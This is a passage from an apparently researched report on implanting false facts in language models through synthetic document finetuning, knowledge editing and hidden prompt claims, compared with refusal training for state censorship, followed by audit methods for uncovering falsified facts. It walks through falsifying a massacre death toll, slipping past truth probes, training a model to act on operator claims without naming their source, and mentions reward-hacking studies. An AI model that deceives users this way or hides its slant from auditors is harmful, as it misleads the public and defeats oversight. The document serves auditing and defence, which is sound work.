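The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and started each synthetic document with a special tag, which they did not train the model to produce. Without the web pages and the tag, the finished model tended to mention the claim in answers to unrelated questions. With the tag, the model can associate the constant talk of cake temperatures with tagged documents instead of with text in general.

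The training is ordinary next-token prediction. The researchers started with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had already been post-trained, and used a common shortcut called LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a pair of much smaller matrices alongside each large one. The product of each pair, called an adapter, corrects the large matrix.

The documents worked best when they agreed with the description and stated the claim directly. Realism mattered much less, and attributing the claim to well-known institutions instead of invented ones made no clear difference. Varying the documents had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions about the claim, but it made the model much better at applying the claim to questions about its distant consequences. Paraphrases can teach a model to repeat a statement, but documents that use the statement for different purposes also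 teach it what follows from the statement.

### Lessons from 2026

Researchers now use this method widely, mostly to prepare models for safety tests, but the details vary. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a pipeline with 11 key facts, 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type, for a total of 33,000 ideas. Each idea produced one to ten documents. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 56,000 documents and 200 million tokens, ten times as many tokens as Slocum and colleagues used. Its documents presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test to get a high score) as compatible with good behaviour. The training did not have the protective effect the researchers were looking for, so a large collection of documents does not guarantee a deep change in the model.

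The safety organisation Apollo Research, in *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (2026), recommends generating about five documents first, reading them and correcting the description before generating the rest. Language models repeat themselves when they write in bulk. The name "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times in Apollo's documents before the team added a list of things to avoid and supplied random names.

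Apollo's larger difficulty was that a model could answer direct questions about a claim correctly but ignore the claim while working on a task. For instance, a document saying that European regulators prefer defensive programming might have no effect when the model rewrites a program. Documents about how those regulators want programmers to handle errors in that kind of program worked better. The team also wanted the claim to come up more readily, so it stopped using the special tag and, in some experiments, left out the ordinary web pages.

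Apollo also found that fewer, longer documents could work. About 9,600 documents of roughly 2,100 tokens each matched the total number of tokens Slocum and colleagues used. Within that total, showing the model a smaller set of documents three times often gave better results than showing it a larger set once.

The training has side effects. Because the documents do not look like conversations, a model trained on them can fail to end an answer and run on into random text. This happened in 2% to 10% of answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but almost never with Kimi K2.5. The altered models also did worse on standard tests of ability. Apollo accepts that training on documents after post-training is not ideal. In a comment on Apollo's post, another researcher reported avoiding the drop in ability by training on the documents before post-training.

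That order can also change what post-training teaches. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about how the models should behave, then on the same examples of good answers. The models could end up with different values depending on the documents. The study covered values, so it does not show that the same would happen with contested facts. The order is practical mainly for developers, since anyone else would have to repeat the post-training.

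Ordinary document training needs a new run for each set of claims. To avoid this, Sutradhar and Roger (2026, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*) trained one model on documents about thousands of false claims, and placed the relevant claim in a marked part of the prompt before each document. The model learned to treat any claim in that position as true, and it often acted on claims that had not appeared in training. An operator of such a model could change the false claim by editing a line of text. The published weights would contain a general tendency to accept claims placed there, while the false claim would stay in the operator's hidden instructions.

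### Compared with refusal training and steering

To train a model to give a false account of 4 June, a developer has to invent a different answer to each question and keep the answers consistent. A developer who trains a model to refuse has to know which topics to cover but doesn't have to invent anything, because the model can respond to every question about 4 June with "I can't discuss this".

| Method | What changes | What someone must know first | Does it travel with published weights? |
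|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | One matrix in one layer | The subject, relation and new object, and where to edit | Yes |
| MEMIT and AlphaEdit | One matrix in each of several layers | The same for every fact | Yes |
| Synthetic document finetuning | An adapter across many layers, or the weights themselves | A detailed false account and its consequences | Yes, if the developer merges the adapter into the weights |
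| Refusal training | An adapter or the weights themselves | The topics and a suitable reply | Yes, on the same condition |
| Activation steering | Activations while the model runs | Prompts that draw the behaviour and prompts that do not | No, unless someone writes the shift into the weights |

The methods also differ in how many examples they need and how much of the model they change. *Position: Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ROME can change a fact using a single example and alters at most 1% of the weights, that MEMIT alters at most 3.4%, and that LoRA needs hundreds of examples or more. But methods other than knowledge editing can make small changes to the weights too. Slocum and colleagues also implanted claims with rank-one adapters, which have the same mathematical form as a ROME edit, although the model had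 to go through the documents ten times instead of once.

Knowledge editing and activation steering are more similar than they appear in the table. ROME finds v* by searching for a change in activations that produces the false answer, much as someone might search for a steering direction. Plain steering then applies the same shift to every text, whereas ROME writes the change into W, so that it appears in full when the key matches the chosen subject and only weakly, or not at all, for other keys. An edit is therefore better suited to a single fact, and steering to a general behaviour such as refusing or deflecting questions.

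None of these methods sets out to delete the original fact, so the model may still contain it.

People can publish altered copies of open-weight models with little scrutiny. Youssef and colleagues point out that platforms such as Hugging Face do not check whether an uploaded model has undergone the changes its description claims. Outsiders can alter a closed model only through a training service that the company offers. Slocum and colleagues used OpenAI's service to implant false claims in GPT-4.1, training it on invented conversations because the service did not accept plain documents. This changed only their own version of the model, not the public one.

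## How well implanted facts hold and what they cost compared with refusal

Users rephrase questions, argue with answers and ask about related matters, so a government would gain little from a false fact that a model gives only in reply to one direct question. Slocum and colleagues tested how well implanted facts hold up under this kind of use, a property they call belief depth. They measured whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it keeps to the claim when challenged, and whether its activations represent the claim like genuine knowledge.

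### Twenty-four false facts

The researchers implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and sorted them by how plausible they were.

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Earlier events | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 (they voted not to) |
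| Recent events | 5 | An uprising against the Assad regime in Syria failed in December 2024 |

The model's training text contradicts the false versions of the earlier events but contains nothing about the recent events, which happened after its cutoff date.

The team compared document training with AlphaEdit and with a written instruction at the start of the conversation. They had Claude write 20 persuasive versions of the instruction and kept the one that worked best. Another model then judged whether each answer matched the false account or the true one, and the researchers excluded the answers it judged ambiguous. Their figures therefore cover only answers that clearly matched one account, so a model that had merely become vague would not count as a failure.

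### Use and challenge

To test whether models would apply the false claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, the researchers asked them to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The instructed and document-trained models usually relied on the false claim unless it was egregious, while the models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not. Document training sometimes affected answers on distantly related topics. For example, training on a false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

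Instructions stopped working when the researchers challenged the models. In one test, they told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. The instructed and edited models then said that Kansas voters had defeated the amendment, but the document-trained model still said that it had passed. In a debate with a second model, the document-trained model attributed the narrow victory to high turnout in rural counties, a detail from the invented description.

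Document training worked less well for the egregious claims. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but labelled it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Longer reasoning made almost no difference to how well the implanted claims held. The researchers implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. The model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. One answer mentioned the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still chose 450°F. The researchers suspect that current training gives models little practice in questioning what they have learned, so a future model might be better at rejecting implanted claims.

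Outside evidence had much more effect. When a simulated web search returned the true account, the document-trained models often abandoned the false one. A search result containing the false account persuaded the unaltered model about as well on most kinds of claim. The models seem to defer to search results, whether or not they are true. An implanted fact would therefore hold best in a chatbot that searches the web when the search returns the official account or nothing, and a government can help bring this about by censoring websites.

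Older associations may remain even when an implanted claim passes such tests. The model in *Shallow Beliefs* kept asserting its implanted claim when challenged, but the old association still appeared in later training.

### What the probes caught and missed

Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe on the models' internal activations to separate ordinary true statements from false ones, such as whether a named airline is a company or a plant. They then applied it to the implanted claims. For all but the most egregious claims, the probe usually classified the false version as true and the original fact as false. It did the same for the instructed models, although those stopped asserting the claims under pressure. An auditor who relied on a standard truth probe would therefore tend to accept the false version as true.

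The researchers then tested the probe under more favourable conditions. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects on which they had not trained the model. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the remaining one and repeated this for every subject. They included the implanted true claims to stop the probe from simply learning to recognise synthetic documents.

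This adversarial probe caught most of the false claims, but it missed all the recent events and three of the five earlier ones. When the researchers left out the implanted true claims, the probe could also use traces of the synthetic training, and it caught more of the earlier events. It still largely missed two of those and all the recent ones.

The test favours the auditor because the researchers trained the probe on other false claims they had implanted in the same model, and a real auditor would have no list of such claims. A successful detection also does not prove that the model represents a claim as false. The synthetic documents contained words such as "surprising" more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe appears to have used this difference.

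### Which class a contested fact resembles

Several of the 24 claims are political, including the Kansas vote, the fall of an Estonian government and a story that Western intelligence agencies invented the Berlin Wall. None is about an event that a state censors, so any conclusion about contested facts is an inference.

The best guide to how well a false fact will hold is the probability the unaltered model assigns to it when choosing between the true and false versions. In most of the tests by Slocum and colleagues, this probability explained nearly 60% of the variation in how well document training worked. Contested facts vary on this measure. A flat denial that soldiers killed anyone in Beijing in June 1989 would probably be hard to implant and easy to expose because, like the Berlin Wall story, it contradicts a great deal of text in many languages.

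A lower death toll is more like the Kansas claim, which keeps the vote but changes its result. It may be even easier to implant if historians' estimates vary. An arrest that only a few websites reported is closest to the recent events, because the model's training data contains little that contradicts a false account. If the comparison holds, document training could falsify little-known events most easily, and the adversarial probe would be most likely to miss those falsehoods. A model that has already learned the official account from state media would also be easier to train to adopt it fully.

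### False facts supplied in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger also measured how well their model accepted the claims placed in its prompt. They counted an answer as a success only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions about claims it had never seen, Qwen3-8B succeeded 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 other claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

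For comparison, they trained 25 separate models, each on one false claim, using 10,000 documents per model. The shared model did almost as well as these on questions about a claim's consequences and on rough estimates, but worse on recent events. It also abandoned a false claim more readily when a user insisted twice that reliable sources contradicted it.

The researchers then rewarded the model for following the claim without naming its source. Its scores improved, but the reward closely resembled the measure of success, so the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the prompt. To check this, they translated its activations into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared much less strongly than when the unaltered model processed the same claims, so they found no sign that the trained model internally represented the claims as untrue.

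A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, cited the prompt more often. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 claims, it followed the claim about 90% of the time, but in at most 20% of cases did it do so without citing the prompt. A chatbot that tells users about "the provided facts" would expose the operator.

The study also found that models trained separately for each claim lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as nonexistent places and substances, while the shared model kept most of it. Standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic didn't reveal this loss.

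### Facts that should change together

Changing one fact usually requires changing others, and researchers call these consequences ripple effects. *ChainEdit* (2025) gives the example of an edit that assigns a girl a new father. The model still names her original mother, although under the example's rule her mother should now be the new father's wife.

*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses an edit that gives the musician Prince a different sibling to explain several standard tests of ripple effects. *SUIT* (2025) reports how two established methods scored on such tests after 100 edits about well-known subjects. The examples in the table illustrate the tests, and a higher score is always better.

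| Test | Example | AlphaEdit | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements that follow logically | The new sibling's sibling is Prince | 21% | 19% |
| Facts about the new answer | The profession of Prince's sibling | 48% | 26% |
| Indirect descriptions of the subject | The sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 0% | 0% |
| Other names for the subject | The sibling of Prince Rogers Nelson | 100% | 13% |
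| Other facts that should stay the same | Prince's mother | 60% | 22% |

AlphaEdit's edits held perfectly when a question used a different name for the subject, but failed whenever the question identified the subject only by description. The method introduced in *SUIT* also scored zero on the description test, so the failure may be partly due to the test. AlphaEdit's other scores still show that most logical consequences of the edits did not follow and that many facts changed when they should have stayed the same.

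Some edits may do little more than associate a name with a word. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". They tended to answer "English" even after being edited to say that her mother tongue was *not* English. All nine methods tested failed on negated sentences, and all did much worse when the model had to mark the new fact as true or false.

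Small models can complete negative sentences wrongly even without an edit, so the first result may exaggerate the damage. Failures on the true-or-false test are harder to attribute to this weakness, because the test uses an ordinary question about the same fact. A model with an edited death toll might give the official number when asked how many people died, then reject that number in a true-or-false question.

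### Falsifying one death toll

Suppose soldiers killed 800 people at three places in a city over two nights, and a government wants models to say that 40 people died, all on the first night. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) helps count the changes this requires by separating facts that must change with an edit from nearby facts that must stay the same. If a model learns of a new American president, for example, its answer about the First Lady has to change but its answer about the capital does not.

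For the invented massacre, a modest list of statements that would have to change looks like this:

| Statements | Number |
|---|---|
| The total number of deaths | 1 |
| The number at each of three places | 3 |
| The number on each of two dates | 2 |
| Accounts by four witnesses who saw more than 40 bodies | 4 |
| The records of two hospitals | 2 |
| A list of victims, foreign sanctions and an annual memorial | 3 |
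| A comparison with another massacre | 1 |
| Total | 16 |

An edit works in only one direction, so a question that begins with the number or the witness could need its own edit, which brings the total to as many as 32. The subject's name also consists of different tokens in different languages. If each of five languages needs separate edits, the total reaches as many as 160. These edits must not change the date of the first shooting, the name of the city or the death tolls of other massacres.

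At the speed *Position* gives for MEMIT on a model with seven billion weights, 160 edits would take about 45 minutes, so computing time is not the obstacle. The hard part is finding all the statements, writing a consistent false version of each and checking that the edits have not interfered with one another. With document training, the developer puts the same 16 statements into one description, and the documents spread them. Refusal training does not require the developer to find these statements or write false versions of them.

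### The argument that edits are cheap and stealthy

In *Position*, Youssef and colleagues argue that knowledge editing suits malicious actors. Free software with worked examples lets people with little programming skill use the methods. Changing ten facts in a model with seven billion weights takes almost 170 seconds with MEMIT and less than seven with MEND, which first requires training a helper network. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave the requested answer 99.8% of the time, and it usually did so even when the question was reworded. The edited model runs no slower than before. A user who notices an error will probably take it for an ordinary AI mistake.

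Some single ROME edits have made a model unusable, and long series of changes have made models lose earlier edits. Later versions of the editing software avoid many of these failures.

Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence for the argument in *EditRisk-Bench*. They used ROME to insert misinformation into Llama-3-8B and then ran four general tests. Scores fell from 62.2% to 61.1% on yes-or-no questions, from 33.0% to 31.9% on general knowledge and from 85.2% to 83.9% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The arithmetic score stayed at 99.6%, which is so high for this model that the test may not have worked properly. The other scores are more believable, and a buyer who checked only scores like these would see nothing wrong.

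The same benchmark shows that the edits were stealthy only on general tests. Mao and colleagues asked the edited models about facts that should not have changed. Across three models, ROME and MEMIT left only 37% to 50% of those answers unchanged. Anyone who compared an edited model's answers on nearby subjects with the original's would have found many differences.

The edits also carried over poorly to a separate set of questions that required several steps. The models recalled 86% to 100% of the new facts when asked about each one alone, but combined them correctly only 16% to 24% of the time, hardly more often than before the edits. The scoring was generous, since a model needed to get only one of several wordings of a question right.

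WISE, an editing method that keeps new facts in a separate memory, did better. It left every unrelated answer unchanged in all three models, but its accuracy on multi-step questions was still only 26% to 48%. Someone inspecting the model's files could also notice the extra memory.

Plausibility mattered for edits too. After editing with ROME, Llama-3-8B answered 46% of the multi-step questions correctly when the new facts reflected real changes over time, but 21% when they were invented. Mao and colleagues found it harder to insert specialised false claims than everyday ones, which complicates the idea that obscure events are easiest to falsify. The specialised claims concerned subjects such as cell biology, though, so they may be a poor guide to little-known arrests.

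Document training largely avoids the weaknesses of shallow edits but needs far more material. Slocum and colleagues found that models began to adopt a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Generating the full set of 40,000 documents for each claim cost about $80 with one commercial model and $16 with a cheaper one. At those prices, documents for 100 contested facts would cost between $1,600 and $8,000, plus the computing for training, which might deter an amateur but not a government.

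The documents do not have to be convincing either. In one experiment, each began with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The warning weakened models' belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on their belief in the others. For plausible claims, the researchers could replace most of the 40,000 documents with repeated passes over a smaller set, without any loss. The main expense is probably paying people to write the false account and check the results.

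### The comparison with refusal

None of these studies measures the effort needed to train a model to refuse a political topic, so the refusal side of the comparison is an estimate. Youssef and colleagues say that changing one fact through LoRA usually takes hundreds of examples or more, and teaching a single stock reply is unlikely to be harder. Steering takes even less effort, because García-Ferrero and colleagues found a direction for refusal with about 1,100 prompts and no training. The last row of the table is based on this reasoning and on the behaviour of deployed models.

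| Method | Material | Covers | Side effects | New wordings and languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge edit | One sentence per statement | One statement | Changes to nearby facts | Uneven across wordings; probably a new edit for each language |
| Document training | 2,000 to 40,000 documents per claim | One connected account | Too many mentions of the subject; a weaker sense of what is real | Holds across wordings and in four tested languages |
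| False claim in the prompt | Documents on hundreds or thousands of claims, written once | Whatever the operator puts in the prompt | The model may name its source | Holds across wordings, less well under pressure |
| Refusal training | Probably hundreds of examples | A whole topic | Refusals of harmless questions | May need examples in each language and for new code words |

A single edit requires the fewest resources of any change in the table, but it is a poor substitute for refusal because it changes little beyond the edited statement. Adding more edits can lower accuracy. When Mao and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 new facts through the prompt, the best method's accuracy on multi-step questions fell from 70% with one edited case to 46% with 3,000.

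The side effects of document training can be harder for users to notice than those of refusal. DeepSeek's refusal to give travel advice about the Great Wall was obvious to anyone who asked. A model trained on a false story about the approval of a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, mentioned the drug when asked about careers in health policy. The researchers used web pages and a special tag to prevent such slips, but some still occurred.

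In the available tests, false claims implanted through document training carry over between languages better than refusals do. Slocum and colleagues trained only on English documents, and the false claims held as well in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English. They did not test Chinese. When Waight and colleagues trained Llama on Chinese state media, the effect was weaker in English than in Chinese, so false claims may not always carry over so well. Refusals can also be limited to one language. GLM-Z1, for example, answered questions in English that it refused to discuss in Chinese.

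Refusal and implanted facts both need upkeep. Someone has to teach a refusing model, or its filter, each new code name, such as "May 35th". If the official account changes, a developer who used document training has to write new documents and train the model again.

The main advantage of falsification is that users do not see it, whereas refusals are visible and an auditor can count them. But developers can also avoid visible refusals without inventing facts by using official framing, which had replaced refusal in the newest Qwen models that Frank tested. A vague answer about stability and unity contains no death toll, so it cannot contradict the hospital records. Developers therefore have a reason to reserve falsification for the few questions where leaving out the number would itself look suspicious.

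## Finding falsified facts by questioning the model

Most outsiders can't inspect a chatbot's internals, so they have to look for falsified facts in its answers. They can still run a useful audit if they decide in advance which facts to check, what to compare the answers with and how many questions to ask.

### Choosing the reference facts

*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, July 2026) reported that a DeepSeek model had answered that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps. A second model, distilled from the first, answered that the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". One of the two answers is wrong, but an auditor needs a list of reference facts to tell which.

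Narrow facts are the easiest to defend. For example, video and witnesses can settle whether Hong Kong police used force against passengers inside Prince Edward station on 31 August 2019. That fact is on the list that Casademunt and colleagues compiled for their study of censored models. They wanted each fact to make a single claim and include its date and place, so that anyone could check it without seeing the question. Not every item meets this standard. The list also includes the claim that the lack of a transparent investigation into the incident deepened public suspicion, a causal claim that is much harder to verify.

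Each fact also needs several independent sources. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) checked 31 facts on subjects sensitive in China against the BBC, Reuters and academic work, though the two news organisations are both based in London and may rely on the same witnesses. *Red AI?* (2023) instead drew 533 questions from official documents that the American and Chinese authorities had published over 20 years, so that no single government's concerns determined the list. A government's own records are stronger evidence still when they confirm something that embarrasses it. If independent estimates of a number differ, the auditor can count an answer as false only when it falls outside their whole range, and drop the question if the official figure lies inside that range.

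*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of this kind, with 500 disputed events from 45 countries and regions. For each event, it gives one account based on mainstream scholarship and one that a government or movement has promoted. The promoted account helps auditors distinguish falsification from ordinary error. In 1957, for instance, a tank of nuclear waste exploded at Kyshtym in the Urals, and Soviet officials either kept silent or described a small industrial accident. When asked to write a museum label about a major Soviet accident of that year, one model described a burst dam. That answer is false, but it doesn't match the Soviet account, so the model probably made it up.

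Scoring can distort the result as much as the choice of facts. Ortu and colleagues had three AI judges decide whether each answer was closer to the scholarly account. By majority vote, five medium-sized models departed from it in 11% to 32% of their answers, mostly by softening or omitting the worst facts. But the rate for one of the models, GPT-4.1-mini, was 8% with Qwen3 as the judge and 28% with Google's Gemma 3. The fact-by-fact scoring that Casademunt and colleagues used depends less on the judge's opinion.

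The wording of the question also affects the answer. When Ortu and colleagues explicitly asked for the promoted version of an event, the models departed from the scholarly account 81% to 97% of the time. Audit questions should be neutral, because a false answer to a leading question may show only that the model is following instructions.

### The objection that the auditor has an official account too

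An audit of this kind could replace one government's account with another's, since governments run such audits themselves. *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December 2025 by NIST, the American standards agency, scores a Chinese model by the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that its answers agree with. In an earlier evaluation, NIST reported that DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives as American models did. The United States competes with China in AI, so it has an interest in that result. A party's talking points can also be true, so a count of agreement with them is only as reliable as the evidence that each one is false.

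An auditor does not have to be neutral if opponents can check the work. They can do so if the auditor publishes the questions, the reference facts, their sources and the scoring rules before the test, and all the answers afterwards. A critic who disputes one fact can then remove it and recalculate the score. Ortu and colleagues released their pairs of accounts so that others could contest them, and they expect some bias. No professional historian took part, most of the sources are in English or from Western scholarship, and seven countries supply 84% of the events. Auditors can also include facts that embarrass their own government and score them by the same rules.

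None of this removes the bias in choosing what to ask about. Every fact on a list can be true even if someone chose the list to make one country look bad. An audit can therefore support the claim that a model contradicts twelve particular documented facts much better than it can support a ranking of models by honesty.

### Matched events

A wrong answer might reflect ignorance, so the auditor also asks about similar events that the suspected government has no reason to hide. Frank paired Tiananmen with Kent State, the detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang with the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, and Tibet with Western Sahara. If both events in a pair are equally well documented and the model is wrong about only one, general ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

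Good comparison cases are hard to find. The American government has apologised for the internment of Japanese Americans, so its publications give the same main facts as its critics do. A closer match for Xinjiang would be a detention campaign that another government still denies.

Matching can also control for a model's general caution about politics. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested how willing 19 models were to write about 50 accurate claims critical of China, compared with harmless claims. The difference was less than 10 percentage points for ten of the models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was willing to write about 83% of the claims critical of China but only 70% of the harmless ones, so its reluctance was not specific to China. The test did not measure whether the resulting text was accurate.

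Sometimes the matched questions also elicit official messaging. For *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), the Slovak research institute CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories. On politically sensitive topics, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 switched to Chinese party messaging in about a third of its answers, whichever country the question concerned. When asked how Australia views the international order, it soon moved on to the leadership of the Communist Party of China. If an auditor used such questions as the matched set, both sets would score badly and the difference between them would be close to zero.

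The models gave clean answers to questions about food and geography, except when the questions concerned Taiwan, so the audit should include a few food and geography questions as a second comparison. CEIAS asked each model each question only once per language and used Claude to score the answers. It also reached the models through a service that passes requests to different hosts, which may add their own instructions. The small models that Frank ran himself stayed neutral on the Western events in his test, so this kind of spillover does not occur in every model.

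### The same question in several languages

A developer may restrict a model mainly in the language of the country where it operates. NIST found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found a similar pattern in two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, which refused questions about political figures especially often in Russian.

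A model can pass this test and still give the official account. Party messaging took over or displaced 24% of the English answers CEIAS collected and 59% of the Chinese ones on the ten topics where it was most common. But the rate for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 was about 14% in both languages.

Differences in training text can also make an untampered model fail. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini refused none of Frank's English questions but about a fifth of his Chinese ones. Part of that difference may come from his design, since the English questions ranged from neutral to provocative while the Chinese ones covered only the two most provocative levels. An auditor should ask the same questions in each language, have a second person check the translation by translating it back, and also put the questions to a model from another country.

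The score sheet needs a separate category for ignorance. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, some apparent refusals were only statements that the model had no information about the politician in question. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a test about Taiwan's sovereignty, counts complete refusals and evasive answers separately.

### Repeated questions and questions about consequences

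Because a model draws its words at random, one false answer does not show that the model lacks the truth. If it gives the true answer with probability p, the chance of seeing that answer at least once in n separate conversations is

1 - (1 - p)ⁿ

If the model has a 5% chance of giving the true answer on each attempt, ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing it at least once, and 59 attempts have a 95% chance. Wrong answers are also informative. A model that is guessing a death toll will probably give a different number each time, whereas one that has learned a particular false number should repeat it. A common misconception would also recur, so repetition is only a hint of falsification.

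An auditor can also ask about the consequences of a suspected falsehood without mentioning the falsehood. In the invented massacre, for example, 800 people died over two nights, but the official toll is 40, all on the first night.

| Question, each in a new conversation | If 800 died | If 40 died |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone die on the second night? | Yes | No |
| Did any witness report more than 40 bodies? | Yes | No |
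| Did more people die than in a flood that killed 200? | Yes | No |

If a model gives 40 as the total but answers yes to all three questions, someone may have altered one statement without changing the related ones. The auditor should also describe the event and ask for its name, in case an edit works in only one direction.

Unaltered models also contradict themselves, especially on questions that take several steps. The auditor should therefore ask the same questions about an undisputed event of similar fame, and suspect tampering only if the model does clearly worse on the disputed one. Inconsistent answers are stronger evidence of tampering than consistent answers are of its absence, because training on synthetic documents can also teach a model what would follow from the false claim.

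### How many questions an audit needs

Suppose an auditor asks n questions about censored events and n about matched ones, and the share of false answers is near 50% in both groups. The number required in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × (1 - 0.5) / d²

Here d is the smallest gap the auditor wants to detect. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size if it exists. For a gap of 20 percentage points, n = 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.04 = 98 questions per group. Halving the gap to 10 points quadruples n to 392.

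By the same formula, a test with 32 questions per group can detect only gaps of about 35 points or more, and a test with eight per group can detect only gaps of 70 or more. It is therefore no surprise that many of the gaps in Frank's first screen of 46 models vanished when he added questions. Rates far from 50% are easier to tell apart. For instance, distinguishing 5% from 25% takes about 46 questions per group.

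Repeating a question gives the auditor less information than asking a new one. Suppose the auditor asks ten questions ten times each, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5. The 100 answers then provide about as much information as 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 18 answers to different questions. Testing many models also produces false alarms, since a test with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about two out of 40 models that have no falsified facts.

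When a claim is about a country's developers, asking more questions cannot make up for testing too few models. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* points out that eight models can be divided into two groups of four in only 70 ways. So even if all four Chinese models scored worse than all four American ones, a random division would produce the same split one time in 70.

These numbers apply to a general slant. If a developer had falsified only one of the 98 facts, the average would move by about one point, too little for anyone to notice. When an auditor suspects one particular fact, repeating questions about it and asking about its consequences is more useful than adding topics to the list.

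### Bringing out what a censored model knows

In March 2026 Casademunt and colleagues tested how much of the truth an auditor can recover from models that give false answers. They used GPT-5.2 to write 80 questions on each of 12 topics, such as Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to the country's famine around 1960. Qwen3-32B answered each of the 960 questions five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers for accuracy, with falsehoods lowest and refusals in the middle. The researchers kept the 100 lowest-scoring questions, tuned their methods on ten and tested them on the other 90.

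Each of the more than 1,500 reference facts had to appear in at least three of 20 answers from GPT-4.1-mini and then pass a check by Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

This selection makes the models look worse than they would on typical questions, and it is tailored to one model's failures. Casademunt and colleagues write in their summary that Kimi, GLM and Xiaomi's MiMo score high on honesty, but CEIAS found a lot of party messaging from Kimi. Although the two studies used different model versions and questions, an audit with questions based on another model's mistakes could easily clear a model too soon.

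Each model answered every question ten times. The researchers counted a fact as recovered if the ten answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it. The table shows the share of facts recovered by ordinary questions and by the two methods the researchers tried on all five models.

| Model | Ordinary questions | After truthful examples | As a text to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8% | 85.9% | 85.1% |
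| Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.5% | 49.7% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1% | 92.0% | 86.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 87.4% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 67.2% | 80.5% |

Repetition alone helped. A single ordinary answer from Qwen3-32B mentioned 45% of the facts on average, while ten answers together recovered 69%.

For the first method, the researchers placed 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers before the real question. An auditor can do this through an ordinary chat service. Conversations about random subjects also made the next answer more honest, so the method may work mainly because censorship training weakens late in a long conversation. Using more than 16 examples made the method less effective.

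For the second method, they removed the chat format and gave the model a document to continue. The document contained the question, an evasive reply from a censored Chinese system and the beginning of an unbiased reply. This method requires a service that accepts plain text, or a downloaded copy of the model. The document also hints at the kind of answer the auditor expects, so a model might invent accusations. The auditor can test for this by using the same document with questions about undisputed events.

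Instructing the models to be honest did much less, raising recovery to 76% in Qwen3-32B and leaving it almost unchanged in Qwen3-VL-8B. Letting the models reason before they answered made no significant difference.

An auditor who has the weights can also train a copy of the model to be honest in general. Casademunt and colleagues did this with conversations unrelated to China, in which a model is asked whether its last reply was honest and answers truthfully. The training raised recovery from 26% to 73% in Qwen3-VL-8B but only from 69% to 77% in Qwen3-32B, a smaller gain than the truthful examples achieved without any training. The training data contained none of the missing facts, so the models must have learned them earlier. Training on a standard set of chat examples also made the models more truthful, so some of the improvement may come from weakening the effects of censorship training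 rather than from teaching honesty.

No method removed every falsehood. After honesty training, Qwen3-VL-8B still contradicted 20% of the facts more often than it stated them. When given the text to continue, Qwen3-32B did so for 7.5% of the facts and DeepSeek-R1 for 2%. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 98% of the facts, but it is a poor benchmark because the list of facts came from its own answers.

### Asking a model to judge its own answers

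The same study tested ways to detect false answers without changing how the models answered. The simplest was to show a model one of its own answers, as if another model had written it, and ask whether the answer was accurate. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of false answers that a method flags and the share of true answers that it doesn't flag. Random guessing would score 50%.

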